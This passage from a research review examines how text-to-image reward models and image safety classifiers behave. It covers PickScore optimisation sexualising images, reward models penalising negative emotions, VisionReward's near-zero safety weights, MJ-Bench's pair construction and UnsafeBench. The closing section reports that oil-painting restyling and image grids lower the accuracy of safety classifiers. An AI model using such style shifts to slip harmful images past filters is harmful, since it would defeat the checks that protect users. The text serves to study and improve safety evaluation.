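In *The interaction between pain and attractiveness perception in others*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2020) showed 35 participants pictures of faces in painful and painless situations, and measured both how much pain they saw and how they felt about seeing it. Attractiveness did not significantly affect the pain ratings, but participants reacted less negatively to attractive faces, and this difference was smaller when the pictures showed pain. If the same holds for generated images, attractiveness would be more likely to affect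 labels for the viewer's discomfort, such as one of ImageReward's tick boxes, than labels for how badly someone in the picture is hurt.

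## What PickScore and the LAION aesthetics predictor reward

An attractive face is harmless in itself, but optimising a generator for some of the reward models that favour attractive faces can also make its images more sexual. This evidence concerns the third link, from reward model to generator. The reward models learned from preferences and beauty ratings rather than safety labels, so the evidence is about the side effects of optimising for a high score, not the results of safety tuning.

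### PickScore and sexualized images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used 504 prompts for full-body photos that differ only in the person and the setting. Each prompt specifies "female" or "male", and some add one of six racial or ethnic groups, one of 35 everyday contexts such as eating a pizza, or both. None of the prompts is sexual, although light clothing would fit a few, such as running on the beach.

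Three frozen generators made an image for each prompt. ReNO then adjusted the starting noise for 100 steps to raise the score from a single reward model. The team compared the images before and after in two ways. The first was an NSFW classifier that sorts images into neutral, low, medium and high. The team counted everything except neutral as NSFW, so a mildly suggestive picture counts as much as an explicit one. The second was the share of the visible person that is bare skin below the face, measured in pixels:

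skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

PickScore raised both measures more than any other reward did. The NSFW rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The team calculated these averages by scoring each image 0 or 1 before and after optimization and averaging the differences. The largest rise for any combination of reward model and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α. In the published examples, people lose clothing and take up sexualized poses as the score rises.

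The experiment included an untrained control reward that depends only on how much fine detail an image contains, so it should show what happens when ReNO optimizes for something unrelated to human taste. The paper's main text describes the control as rewarding fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards smoothness. Bare skin is usually smoother than patterned clothing, so a reward for smoothness might increase exposed skin by itself. The gap between women and men under PickScore doesn't depend on the control, but the control can't show how much of the rise is due to PickScore's training.

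Some of the gap may come from the generators. ImageReward and the LAION aesthetics predictor produced similar differences in the NSFW rate between women and men when used with SD-Turbo. If a generator was trained on web images that sexualize women, a small change in the noise may be enough to produce such an image, whatever the reward.

The classifier could also have exaggerated the gap. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that NSFW classifiers may flag some bodies more readily than others, and errors can differ by gender. Comparing each image with its earlier version cancels a constant bias but not a difference in sensitivity. Suppose the classifier flags a woman when 30% of her visible area is bare skin, and a man only at 50%. If optimization took both from 20% to 40%, the classifier would newly flag only the woman. The skin measure applies the same formula to everyone, and it rose 2.3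 times as much for female subjects as for male ones, so the classifier probably didn't create the gap. However, bare skin is not always sexual, and the classifier's bias may still have affected the figures of 19 and 7.

Optimization can also change the apparent race of the people in an image. Another experiment started from images of people of different races and used prompts that mentioned only an occupation. An automated measure classified 89.2% of the originally non-White people as White after optimization with HPS, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White faces highest among otherwise similar images, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest".

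### Whether fine-tuning does the same

ReNO leaves the generator unchanged, so it can find only pictures the generator could already make, whereas fine-tuning affects everything the generator makes afterwards. The search was also more aggressive than in Eyring and colleagues' work, optimizing one reward for 100 steps instead of several for at most 50.

Fine-tuning provides some evidence that PickScore rewards sexual content. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and on HPSv2. They saw more NSFW images after tuning on PickScore than on HPSv2, even for prompts that weren't NSFW. But they give no numbers and don't compare the tuned generators with the original, so the difference may be due to HPSv2 reducing sexual content rather than PickScore increasing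 it.

Jena and colleagues also prove that, with no penalty for departing from the original generator, the optimal tuned generator makes only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. If the picture of a woman eating a pizza that PickScore scores highest is sexualized, stronger tuning would bring all the generator's images for that prompt closer to it.

They attribute the extra NSFW images to the many NSFW prompts left in Pick-a-Pic. An earlier paper by Abdel Magid and others, *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), examined random samples from Pick-a-Pic and found prompts requesting sexually explicit images, violence and child nudity. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025), which trains a generator on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, acknowledges that the generator could produce NSFW content and proposes filtering the data in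 future.

This explanation has a gap. PickScore takes the prompt into account, so it could learn to reward explicitness only when somebody asks for it. PickScore's formula suggests how the preference might spread. Kirstain and colleagues turn the prompt into a vector t and the image into a vector v, and multiply their inner product by a constant T. If m is the average of all prompt vectors and u is what distinguishes a particular prompt, then t = m + u and

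score = T·(m·v) + T·(u·v)

The first term is the same for every prompt, so if training on lurid prompts moves explicit images closer to m, those images score higher for every prompt, including innocent ones. Nobody has tested whether this happened. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chooses a more attractive image than CLIP does, sometimes one that matches the prompt less well. A strong first term would produce this pattern.

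A direct test would be to retrain PickScore without the NSFW pairs and repeat the experiment. If the rise in sexual content disappeared, those pairs were responsible. If it remained, users may have preferred images with more exposed skin even for ordinary prompts.

### How the LAION predictor was built

PickScore and the LAION aesthetics predictor reward different things. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, the aesthetics predictor matched users' choices 56.8% of the time, the same as random guessing. It does not take the prompt as input, and its developer built it to sort photographs from the web rather than to compare two images generated from the same prompt.

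LAION is a nonprofit that compiles open datasets, including the billions of captioned web images behind early versions of Stable Diffusion. Its founder, Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a model that predicts how much people would say they like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The model takes an image's CLIP vector v and calculates

score = w·v + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. More complex networks had slightly lower error, but Schuhmann preferred the rankings from this simple one by eye.

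*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, an audit by Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), found that about 60% of the images used to train the LAION aesthetics predictor came from AVA, a collection of photographs and votes from an online photography contest. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87.4% of those ratings. The rest were logos rated by 18 volunteers.

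The contest votes confound beauty with mood. Voters judged each photograph against others on the same theme, and *AVA: A Large-Scale Database for Aesthetic Visual Analysis* reports that themes with negative emotions, such as fear, tended to receive lower scores. If photographs in a fear contest average 5.0 and those in a landscape contest average 5.6, a score of 5.3 is above average in the first contest but below average in the second. The LAION predictor was trained on each photograph's raw average score, so it could learn that frightening pictures are less beautiful. Subtracting each contest's average from its photographs' scores before training would remove this difference between themes.

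### Which images the predictor selects

Schuhmann applied the predictor to 2.37 billion images with English captions and released subsets with different score cutoffs. About 1.2 billion images scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, and only 625,000 at least 6.5. The first version of Stable Diffusion trained on the subset with scores of 5 or more, about a quarter of the English-captioned images. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists an aesthetic score alongside a separate classifier for pornography, so the developers didn't rely on the aesthetic score to remove explicit material.

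Taylor and colleagues examined captions in the set of 1.2 billion and measured whether a word appeared more or less often than expected by chance among images scoring at least 6.5. Captions mentioning women were overrepresented among these high-scoring images, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of the high-scoring images' captions, more than any other identity term they searched for. "Gay" or "gays" appeared in only 102, and "transgender" or its plural in nine.

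Stable Diffusion's training data may not have had the same imbalance, because a high cutoff magnifies small differences. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and pictures of women average 0.2 standard deviations higher than pictures of men. If the cutoff keeps the top quarter, a picture of a woman is about 1.3 times as likely to pass as a picture of a man. If it keeps the top 625,000 of 2.37 billion, a picture of a woman is about 2.1 times as likely to pass. Still, developers often use the 6.5 subset for fine-tuning, where the larger imbalance would apply.

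Captions also don't show whether the women in these pictures are sexualized, but the audit's second part gives a little evidence. In it, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art.

| WikiArt genre | Images | Median score | Share scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
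| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 0.2% |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 5.36 | 0.6% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |

The predictor scores nude paintings lower than portraits, which suggests that it doesn't simply reward nudity. Style may confound this comparison, since nudes may more often come from painters working in less realistic styles, which also score low. The result also may not hold for photographs.

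The low scores for nudes do not necessarily contradict the rise in NSFW images when ReNO optimized the aesthetic score on SD-Turbo, because the first result comes from ranking existing pictures and the second from searching for new ones. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), unrestricted optimization of the starting noise for the aesthetic score kept raising that score while the images' ImageReward and HPSv2 scores fell. Optimization can therefore produce pictures unlike those the predictor ranks highly in a museum collection.

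Taylor and colleagues conclude that the LAION aesthetics predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty. That description may be slightly too narrow, because Impressionist paintings had a median score of 5.89 and realist ones 5.87. The predictor seems to favour recognizable scenes in familiar Western and Japanese styles. No African, Islamic or Egyptian work in the museum's collection reached 6.5. Filtering a safety dataset this way could remove abstract, crude or unfamiliar-looking examples of harm, leaving a safety classifier to learn only from polished ones.

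### Low scores for ugly and unhappy images

Rewarding beauty can also penalise harmless images that are meant to be ugly or sad. *Position* tests this with images that deliberately break aesthetic conventions, a category it defines to exclude unsafe content. A language model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions, adding two to four undesirable qualities to each, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a negative emotion. Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten version.

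The team then gave reward models both images and the rewritten prompt. A larger AI model had already judged which image fit that prompt better, and its judgments agreed well with human ones. A reward model that followed the prompt should usually score the uglier image higher. HPSv3 matched the judge's choice only 38.1% of the time, which is below chance, and HPSv2.1 matched it 56.5% of the time. PickScore reached 85.1%. CLIP, which had no preference training, reached 91.3%, so understanding the prompts wasn't the main difficulty.

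A second test used more closely matched images. The team generated pictures of happy people, then used an image editor to make them angry, fearful or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. Each reward model then chose between the happy and unhappy versions for a prompt that described the negative emotion.

| Model | Ugly-image test | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
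| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for an angry person, HPSv3 preferred the image of a smiling person about four times out of five. The bias doesn't seem to require safety labels, since it is stronger in HPSv3 than in ImageReward, and only ImageReward's raters were asked about harm. One possible reason is that HPSv3 was trained only on pairs with more than 95% agreement among annotators, which would leave out pictures that some people like because they are unsettling.

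HPSv3 scored 2,928 deliberately unpolished photographs an average of 5.9 points lower than clean generated versions of the same subjects, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. This result is harder to interpret because each pair compared a real photograph with a generated image, so HPSv3 may partly reward the look of generated images.

A generator can pick up the bias through tuning. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, DanceFlux's image fit the request no better than the image it had made from the ordinary caption. The team also gave both generators 30 neutral prompts with an emotion inserted and used BLIP to score how clearly the face showed that emotion.

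| Requested emotion | Flux Dev | DanceFlux |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Angry | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Fearful | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Sad | 0.48 | 0.36 |

DanceFlux became better at depicting happiness and worse at depicting every negative emotion. Preference tuning doesn't always have such a large effect on how well a model follows its prompt. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore made the deliberately ugly images more conventionally attractive, but it didn't match the rewritten prompts significantly less often than the original generator.

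### When a brighter mood looks like safety

If a safety measure depends on an image's mood, a generator that stops drawing fear and grief could appear safer without drawing any less violence. *Position* argues that much safety research labels images as violence or self-harm purely because they show negative emotions. The claim is plausible, and the paper cites *Safe Latent Diffusion* as an example, but it gives no figure for how often this happens.

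*Safe Latent Diffusion* uses a nudity detector alongside Q16, which performs poorly on explicit nudity, a category that SMID's photographs hardly include. The detector could make the problem worse because it counts only exposed genitalia. An image of a woman in underwear, like some that PickScore optimization produced, would pass unless Q16 flagged it.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, of which 100 show violence and another 100 show harmless scenes of fear or grief. A classifier flags 80% of the violent images and 30% of the harmless grim ones, 110 in total. Preference tuning then makes 80 of the grim scenes cheerful but doesn't change the violent images. The classifier now flags 80 violent images and six grim ones, 22% fewer than before. This measured improvement could stay the same even if tuning also put 50 people in sexualized poses without exposing their genitals.

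No known study has shown this. The PickScore experiment used everyday prompts and didn't measure violence, while the tests in *Position* excluded unsafe content. Preference tuning might also make generated images less violent, since raters may dislike wounds as well as frowns.

It would be easy to distinguish the two explanations by testing prompts for harmless grim scenes, such as a funeral or a frightened child in a thunderstorm, alongside prompts for violent ones. If tuning made the funerals cheerful but did not remove the stabbings, the generator would have learned to avoid a grim mood. Human raters would need to check what each picture shows, because a classifier that responds to mood could score both sets as improved.

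## How VisionReward and MJ-Bench treat safety

VisionReward, a reward model for images and video, reports the weight it gives to bright colours, cheerful moods and safety. That makes it easier to inspect than PickScore or HPSv3, which produce a single score. MJ-Bench presents a reward model with two images, one of them harmful, and tests which one it scores higher. Both papers mainly concern the second link, from labels to models.

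### How VisionReward scores an image

For *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 48,000 images, a third each from ImageReward's data, HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic. Trained annotators rated them on 18 properties, including symmetry, clarity, brightness, emotion and safety, by choosing from a graded list. The options for safety were "safe", "neutral", "potentially harmful", "harmful" and "very harmful".

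The team then converted each list into yes-or-no questions. Safety became four: whether the image is completely safe, whether it is harmless, whether it avoids obvious harm and whether it avoids serious harm. A "potentially harmful" image gets a no to the first two and a yes to the last two. The team trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to answer about 60 such questions for any image. The score is

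score = Σ wᵢ·xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no. The team chose the weights by logistic regression on 44,000 preference pairs, 24,000 from HPD v2 and 20,000 from ImageReward. This amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

The team also published how well each answer on its own correlates with human preference, and how often the model answers each question correctly.

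| Question | Weight | Correlation with preference | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it show what the prompt describes? | 2.354 | 0.297 | – |
| Is it not monotonous? | 0.211 | 0.271 | 77.0% |
| Are the colours bright? | 0.076 | 0.098 | 63.7% |
| Are the colours not dark? | 0.077 | 0.141 | 82.9% |
| Can it evoke a very positive emotion? | 0.051 | 0.068 | 82.6% |
| Does it avoid evoking a negative emotion? | 0.000 | 0.179 | 76.0% |
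| Is it completely safe? | 0.000 | 0.118 | 78.7% |
| Is it harmless? | 0.000 | 0.106 | 86.4% |
| Does it avoid obvious harm? | 0.012 | 0.109 | 92.4% |
| Does it avoid serious harm? | 0.015 | 0.092 | 92.8% |

The weight on prompt match, 2.354, isn't directly comparable with the others. For images, a separate model scores prompt match anywhere from 0 to 1, so the weighted scores of two images for the same prompt may differ by only a small fraction of 2.354.

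Changing an image's colours from dark to bright adds 0.153 to its VisionReward score, while changing its content from very harmful to completely safe adds 0.027. VisionReward therefore slightly favours a bright, very harmful image over a dark, completely safe one when all the other answers are the same, giving the harmful image a 53% chance of winning. A difference of 0.054 in prompt match would cancel this advantage.

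### Why a zero weight doesn't mean raters ignore harm

Unsafe images may be rare in the preference data. Xu, Huang and colleagues report that annotators seldom chose the extreme options for most properties, and more than half of the pairs come from HPD v2, whose developers filtered out unsafe prompts. If both images in a pair get the same safety answers, the pair provides no information about the weight on safety.

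Rarity can explain a low correlation. Suppose a share q of pairs differ in safety, and raters choose the safer image in a fraction p of those. If the correlation is calculated on differences between paired images, it is about

√q · (2p − 1)

A correlation of 0.118 could mean that every pair differs in safety and raters choose the safer image 56% of the time. It could also mean that only 1.4% of pairs differ and raters choose the safer image every time.

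However, rarity alone is a poor explanation for a weight of zero, because it should make the weight imprecise rather than small, unless the fitting stops too early. In the second case, about 600 of the 44,000 pairs would differ, and a fully fitted regression would give safety a very large weight.

The overlap between answers is a better explanation. For example, a picture of a mangled body may be both harmful and hard to make out, and one of the questions asks whether the image avoids looking fragmented. That answer has a correlation of 0.288 with preference. In an ordinary regression on just these two answers, the weight on "completely safe" is proportional to

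0.118 − 0.288·c

where c is the correlation between the answers. The weight reaches zero when c is about 0.41 and is negative beyond that, even though raters tend to prefer safe images. The four safety answers also overlap with one another by design, because an image that is completely safe must also avoid serious harm.

Xu, Huang and colleagues found that nearly all the answers correlated positively with preference, but that some had negative weights in the regression, which they attribute to overlap. Their algorithm sets every negative weight to zero after each pass through the data, so a zero in the table may have replaced a negative weight of any size.

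The regression also relies on the model's answers, which are sometimes wrong. For example, the model answers "Is the human face beautiful?" correctly only 57% of the time, so the regression could easily miss a real preference for beautiful faces. In VisionReward, this question has a correlation of −0.006 with preference and a weight of zero, but Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv2.1, a reward model trained on HPD data, strongly favours attractive faces.

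The positive correlations don't prove that raters care about harm either, since safe images may also be brighter or better drawn. Fitting the weights separately to the two sources could help test this. Only ImageReward's instructions mentioned harmlessness, so a larger safety weight for its pairs would suggest that its raters considered harm.

For video, all four safety questions have weights and correlations of exactly zero, probably because the model gave nearly every video the same answers.

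### Safety and mood in one category

VisionReward also uses its scores to choose training pairs for DPO. To prevent gains in one area from hiding losses in another, it keeps a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser in every broad category. But safety shares a category with emotion, and under the published weights, a very positive emotion adds 0.051 to that category's score, nearly twice as much as complete safety. A cheerful picture of serious harm could therefore score higher in this category than a safe picture with a neutral mood.

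After the team tuned Stable Diffusion XL in this way, its average safety score rose from −0.008 to −0.001. Tuning on Pick-a-Pic's human choices instead gave −0.009. The published formula can't produce negative scores because its weights are all zero or positive, so the experiment may have used different weights. The team used VisionReward for both tuning and scoring, so the rise doesn't establish that people would find the images safer.

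People may not judge attributes separately even when asked about each one. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images overall and on aesthetics, visual flaws, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present. Every attribute except the presence of requested objects correlated strongly with the overall rating. Safety wasn't one of the attributes.

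The correlations may be real, since a good generator tends to do well at everything. They may also come from raters who like an image and so rate it higher on every scale. Because only one person rated each pair, the two explanations can't be separated using this data. When GPT-4o rated the same pairs, its scores for different attributes were much less correlated. This could mean that it judges the attributes more independently, but its ratings also agreed only moderately with the human ones, and random errors would weaken the correlations too. For a safety dataset, a simple precaution is to have one group of people rate harm and another rate beauty.

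### How MJ-Bench makes its safety pairs

*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) includes a harmful image in every safety pair, which avoids the problem of rare unsafe images. It tests six score models, which output a number directly, and a range of vision-language models current in 2024. The benchmark also covers prompt match, image quality and social bias.

MJ-Bench's toxicity pairs cover crime, shocking images and disgust. MJ-Bench started with prompts known to produce inappropriate images and had a language model delete the one or two most harmful words from each. Stable Diffusion XL then made one image from the original prompt and one from the cleaned version. Because it generated the two images separately, they could differ in more than their harmful content.

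In the example from the team's instructions to the language model, the original prompt includes a "disgusting forest path during autumn", and the cleaned prompt drops the word "disgusting". That word mainly describes how the scene looks, so a reward model could pick the "safer" forest by scoring pleasant pictures above ugly ones.

The NSFW pairs are closer to matched pairs. Chen and colleagues collected images containing nudity, used a detector to find the exposed areas, and had an image-editing model paint clothing or other objects over them, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. They divided the pairs into "evident" and "subtle" nudity and added an "evasive" group, whose captions try to justify the nudity, for example by asking for a Renaissance painting. People checked both kinds of pairs.

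### How ties change the results

A score model has to score the safer image higher by a set margin to get a pair right. If the gap is smaller than the margin, the result is a tie. Chen and colleagues report accuracy both with ties counted as wrong and with ties dropped. If both figures come from the same pairs, the share of ties is

1 − (accuracy with ties counted as wrong) / (accuracy with ties dropped)

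The last two columns of the table use this formula.

| Judge | Accuracy, ties wrong | Accuracy, ties dropped | Ties | Harmful image preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 44.0% | 65.6% | 33% | 23% |
| PickScore | 37.2% | 42.2% | 12% | 51% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 27.0% | 53.6% | 50% | 23% |
| ImageReward | 24.9% | 38.7% | 36% | 39% |
| HPSv2.1 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 54% | 27% |
| CLIP | 12.7% | 33.3% | 62% | 25% |
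| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 100.0% | 65% | 0% |

The aesthetic predictor's 27.0% is well below chance because half of its results were ties. Among the rest, it rated the safer image higher 53.6% of the time, which is close to chance.

PickScore is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when ties count as wrong, but it rated the harmful image higher in about half of all pairs, and GPT-4o never did. In tuning, a tie produces no training pair, while a wrong choice trains the generator toward the harmful image. ImageReward also rated the harmful image higher more often than the safer one, despite its harmlessness criterion.

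BLIP-2 appears to be the best score model on safety, possibly because its score was used the wrong way round. With ties dropped, it chose the image that matched the prompt only 38.8% of the time, worse than guessing at a task it should do well. It chose the undistorted image only 36.5% of the time. Reversing its choices would give 61.2% for prompt match, 63.5% for image quality and 34.4% for safety, all within five points of CLIP's results.

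### Why the two kinds of pair give different results

The score models' accuracy depends heavily on the type of pair.

| Model | Crime | Shocking | Disgust | Evident nudity | Evasive nudity | Subtle nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.7% | 96.6% | 97.6% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 16.6% |
| ImageReward | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.2% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 27.4% |
| HPSv2.1 | 89.7% | 86.2% | 85.7% | 1.1% | 30.8% | 0.6% |
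| PickScore | 89.7% | 82.8% | 88.1% | 3.1% | 48.2% | 2.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 51.7% | 58.6% | 64.3% | 14.6% | 55.2% | 14.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 6.9% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 58.4% | 51.1% | 35.7% |

These figures are best treated as approximate. The aesthetic predictor averages 57.3% on toxicity and 37.5% on nudity, so its overall accuracy can't be 27.0% if all the numbers describe the same test. The published counts for the three toxicity groups also add up to 102 pairs, but the stated total is 92.

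Even so, every model except BLIP-2 was much better on average at choosing the safer image in the toxicity pairs than in the nudity pairs, and this gap is too large to come from small errors.

CLIP's high accuracy on toxicity suggests that prompt match explains much of this. CLIP scores only how well an image fits a text, and the safer image was generated from the cleaned prompt, so CLIP would favour that image if the judges were given the cleaned prompt. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, did much worse on the same pairs. Its accuracy was highest for disgust, where deleting a word is most likely to change how the image looks, but with about 30 to 40 pairs per group, that difference could be chance.

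The nudity pairs have the opposite problem. The safer image is always the edited one, so any flaw left by the editing model makes it look worse. Chen and colleagues made some of the image-quality pairs in a similar way, by repainting a hand or face so that it looked distorted. With ties dropped, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic predictor scored the better-quality image higher about 90% of the time or more. The same sensitivity to flaws may have led them to score the edited images in the nudity pairs lower, whether or not the originals were harmful.

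PickScore's 3.1% on evident nudity also fits Abdel Magid and colleagues' finding that optimizing for PickScore increases bare skin. But these pairs can't show whether PickScore rewards nudity, penalizes editing flaws, or scores the original image higher because the caption fits it better.

Editing a harmless part of the original, such as replacing one hat with another, would put similar flaws in both images. Researchers could also make both kinds of pair from the same harmful images. The two groups now differ in the type of harm, the source of the images, and how the team made the safer version, so the results can't show how much that last difference matters by itself.

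### Tuning generators on the judges' choices

MJ-Bench also provides some evidence about the third link, from model to generator. Chen and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on a different judge's choices. People then ranked the images from the six copies for safety on 100 prompts, with 1 as the best rank.

| Judge used for tuning | Average safety rank | Judge's accuracy, ties wrong | Judge's accuracy, ties dropped |
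|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 1.64 | 13.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.89 | 35.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 1.94 | 26.5% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.10 | 13.4% | 78.9% |
| InternVL | 2.35 | 6.3% | 60.0% |
| HPSv2.1 | 2.39 | 18.8% | 41.3% |

The human ranking follows the judges' accuracy closely when ties are dropped (rank correlation 0.83) but only weakly when ties count as wrong (0.20). Six generators are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense if wrong choices do more harm than ties. HPSv2.1 came last for safety and first for prompt match, so feedback that improves one needn't improve the other. The rankings don't include the untuned generator, so they can't show whether tuning made any of the six safer.

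One published example shows a generator changing an image's appearance instead of its content. The prompt asked for a naked woman admiring scenery. The generator tuned on GPT-4o's choices clothed her, while the one tuned on Gemini Ultra's choices left her naked with her back in shadow, which made the nudity less visible.

### Safety in newer reward models

The later version of *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) expands the benchmark from four areas to six and still finds that vision-language models judge safety more accurately than the smaller score models.

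Some developers now train a separate model for safety, so that a single score doesn't have to cover both aesthetics and harm. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attach interchangeable modules for prompt match, image quality and safety to one vision-language model. They trained the safety module on about 8,100 single images labelled safe or unsafe, with no preference pairs. On MJ-Bench's safety pairs, the better of two versions was 59.2% accurate with ties counted as wrong and 93.6% accurate with ties dropped.

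Two dedicated safety classifiers did far worse on the first measure. LlavaGuard scored 5.6%, although it was right on 90.9% of the pairs it did not score as ties. ImageGuard, which *T2ISafety* (2025) trained on 68,000 manually labelled generated images, tied on every pair. Zhou and colleagues attribute these ties to the small differences between the paired images. A classifier that gives both images the same verdict can't rank them by safety, even if the verdict is correct. On SMID's photographs, which it only had to sort into two classes, ImageGuard had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 73.4, compared with 78.1 for the new safety module.

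Zhou and colleagues didn't steer a generator with the safety module, so its effect on generated images is unknown. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) did tune a generator, separately for quality and for safety, and reports much less unsafe content with image quality preserved. But it measured quality on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so it could have missed a change in style that appears only with prompts likely to produce unsafe images.

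Other recent work leaves safety to separate safeguards or focuses on general preference. *Read It Back* (2026) uses vision-language models as reward models without further training. It warns that when a model rewards its own images, the rewards may not reflect safety requirements, and recommends adding standard safety filters. *RubricRM* (2026) reports results on general preference benchmarks and notes that some pairs in one of them are mislabeled.

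*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes from a public leaderboard. The full reward combines general preference, prompt match, and penalties for unwanted additions and reward hacking, with no separate component for safety. However, the training procedure partly guards against surface cues by randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast and saturation while keeping the voters' labels. If the winning images were usually brighter, this would make brightness less predictive of the winner and encourage the model to use other differences. It wouldn't help with medium or composition, and a night street scene would still be recognisable after a modest increase in brightness.

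## Safety classifiers on photographs and generated art in UnsafeBench

Developers use safety classifiers to remove harmful images from training data and to measure how much harm a tuned generator still produces. A classifier that responds to style can therefore make a generator seem safer than it is and create a confound in the training data. For example, if the classifier misses violence in paintings, filtering will remove violent photographs but leave violent paintings in the data.

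Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared eight classifiers on real and AI-generated images in *UnsafeBench*. They collected the images with 158 search phrases based on the 11 kinds of content that OpenAI's image policy prohibited. The real images came from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images, and the generated ones from Lexica, a gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the images, with a moderate agreement of 0.47. The dataset has 10,146 images, about half from each source, and 4,048 of them are unsafe. The labelling rule does not depend on style, so a painting and a photograph of a stabbing both count as unsafe.

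Five of the classifiers, including Q16, are small, conventional models. The other four are MultiHeaded, which was trained on 800 generated images; Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which compares an image's CLIP vector with those of 20 sensitive concepts; LAION's NSFW_Detector; and an older version of NudeNet, which detects nudity. The remaining three classifiers are vision-language models that were current when the study began. The table gives F1 scores for three of the 11 categories. A dash means the team judged that the classifier doesn't cover that category.

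| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violence, real | Violence, generated | Shocking, real | Shocking, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | – | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.83 | 0.73 | – | – | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.78 | 0.68 | – | – | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | – | – | – |
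| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Flagging every image | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

The last row is calculated from the published image counts. If a share p of the images is unsafe, flagging all of them gives an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). That share differs by source. In the shocking category, it is 27% for real images and 72% for generated ones. Q16's rise from 0.63 to 0.84 therefore doesn't show that it handles generated images better, since flagging every generated image would also score 0.84.

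The mix of safe and unsafe images doesn't fully explain some of the declines. In the violence category, unsafe images are slightly more common among the generated images, which should raise F1, but Q16 and GPT-4V both scored lower on them. In the sexual category, the change in the mix could have lowered the score of Stable Diffusion's filter to about 0.78 at worst, but it fell to 0.73, so the filter must have made errors at a higher rate on the generated images.

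Across all 11 categories, GPT-4V did about equally well on real images (0.712) and generated ones (0.707), but it made many false alarms in some categories. Among images found by searching for hateful content, it flagged 42.5% of the safe ones and missed 14.4% of the unsafe ones, compared with 16.6% and 30.6% for Q16.

### Repainting the same images

Qu and colleagues found that the generated images were noisier and more complex than the real ones and had different CLIP vectors. They then clustered the misclassified images. Among the generated ones, artistic depictions of nudity or fighting stood out, as did grids that combine several small pictures.

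To isolate these features, the team took 20 realistic sexual images and 20 realistic violent images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths. They also rearranged each image into grids of four, nine and 16 smaller pictures. After a manual check for changes in content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector classified the sexual images, and Q16 classified the violent ones. Accuracy generally fell as the painted style became stronger and the grids became larger.

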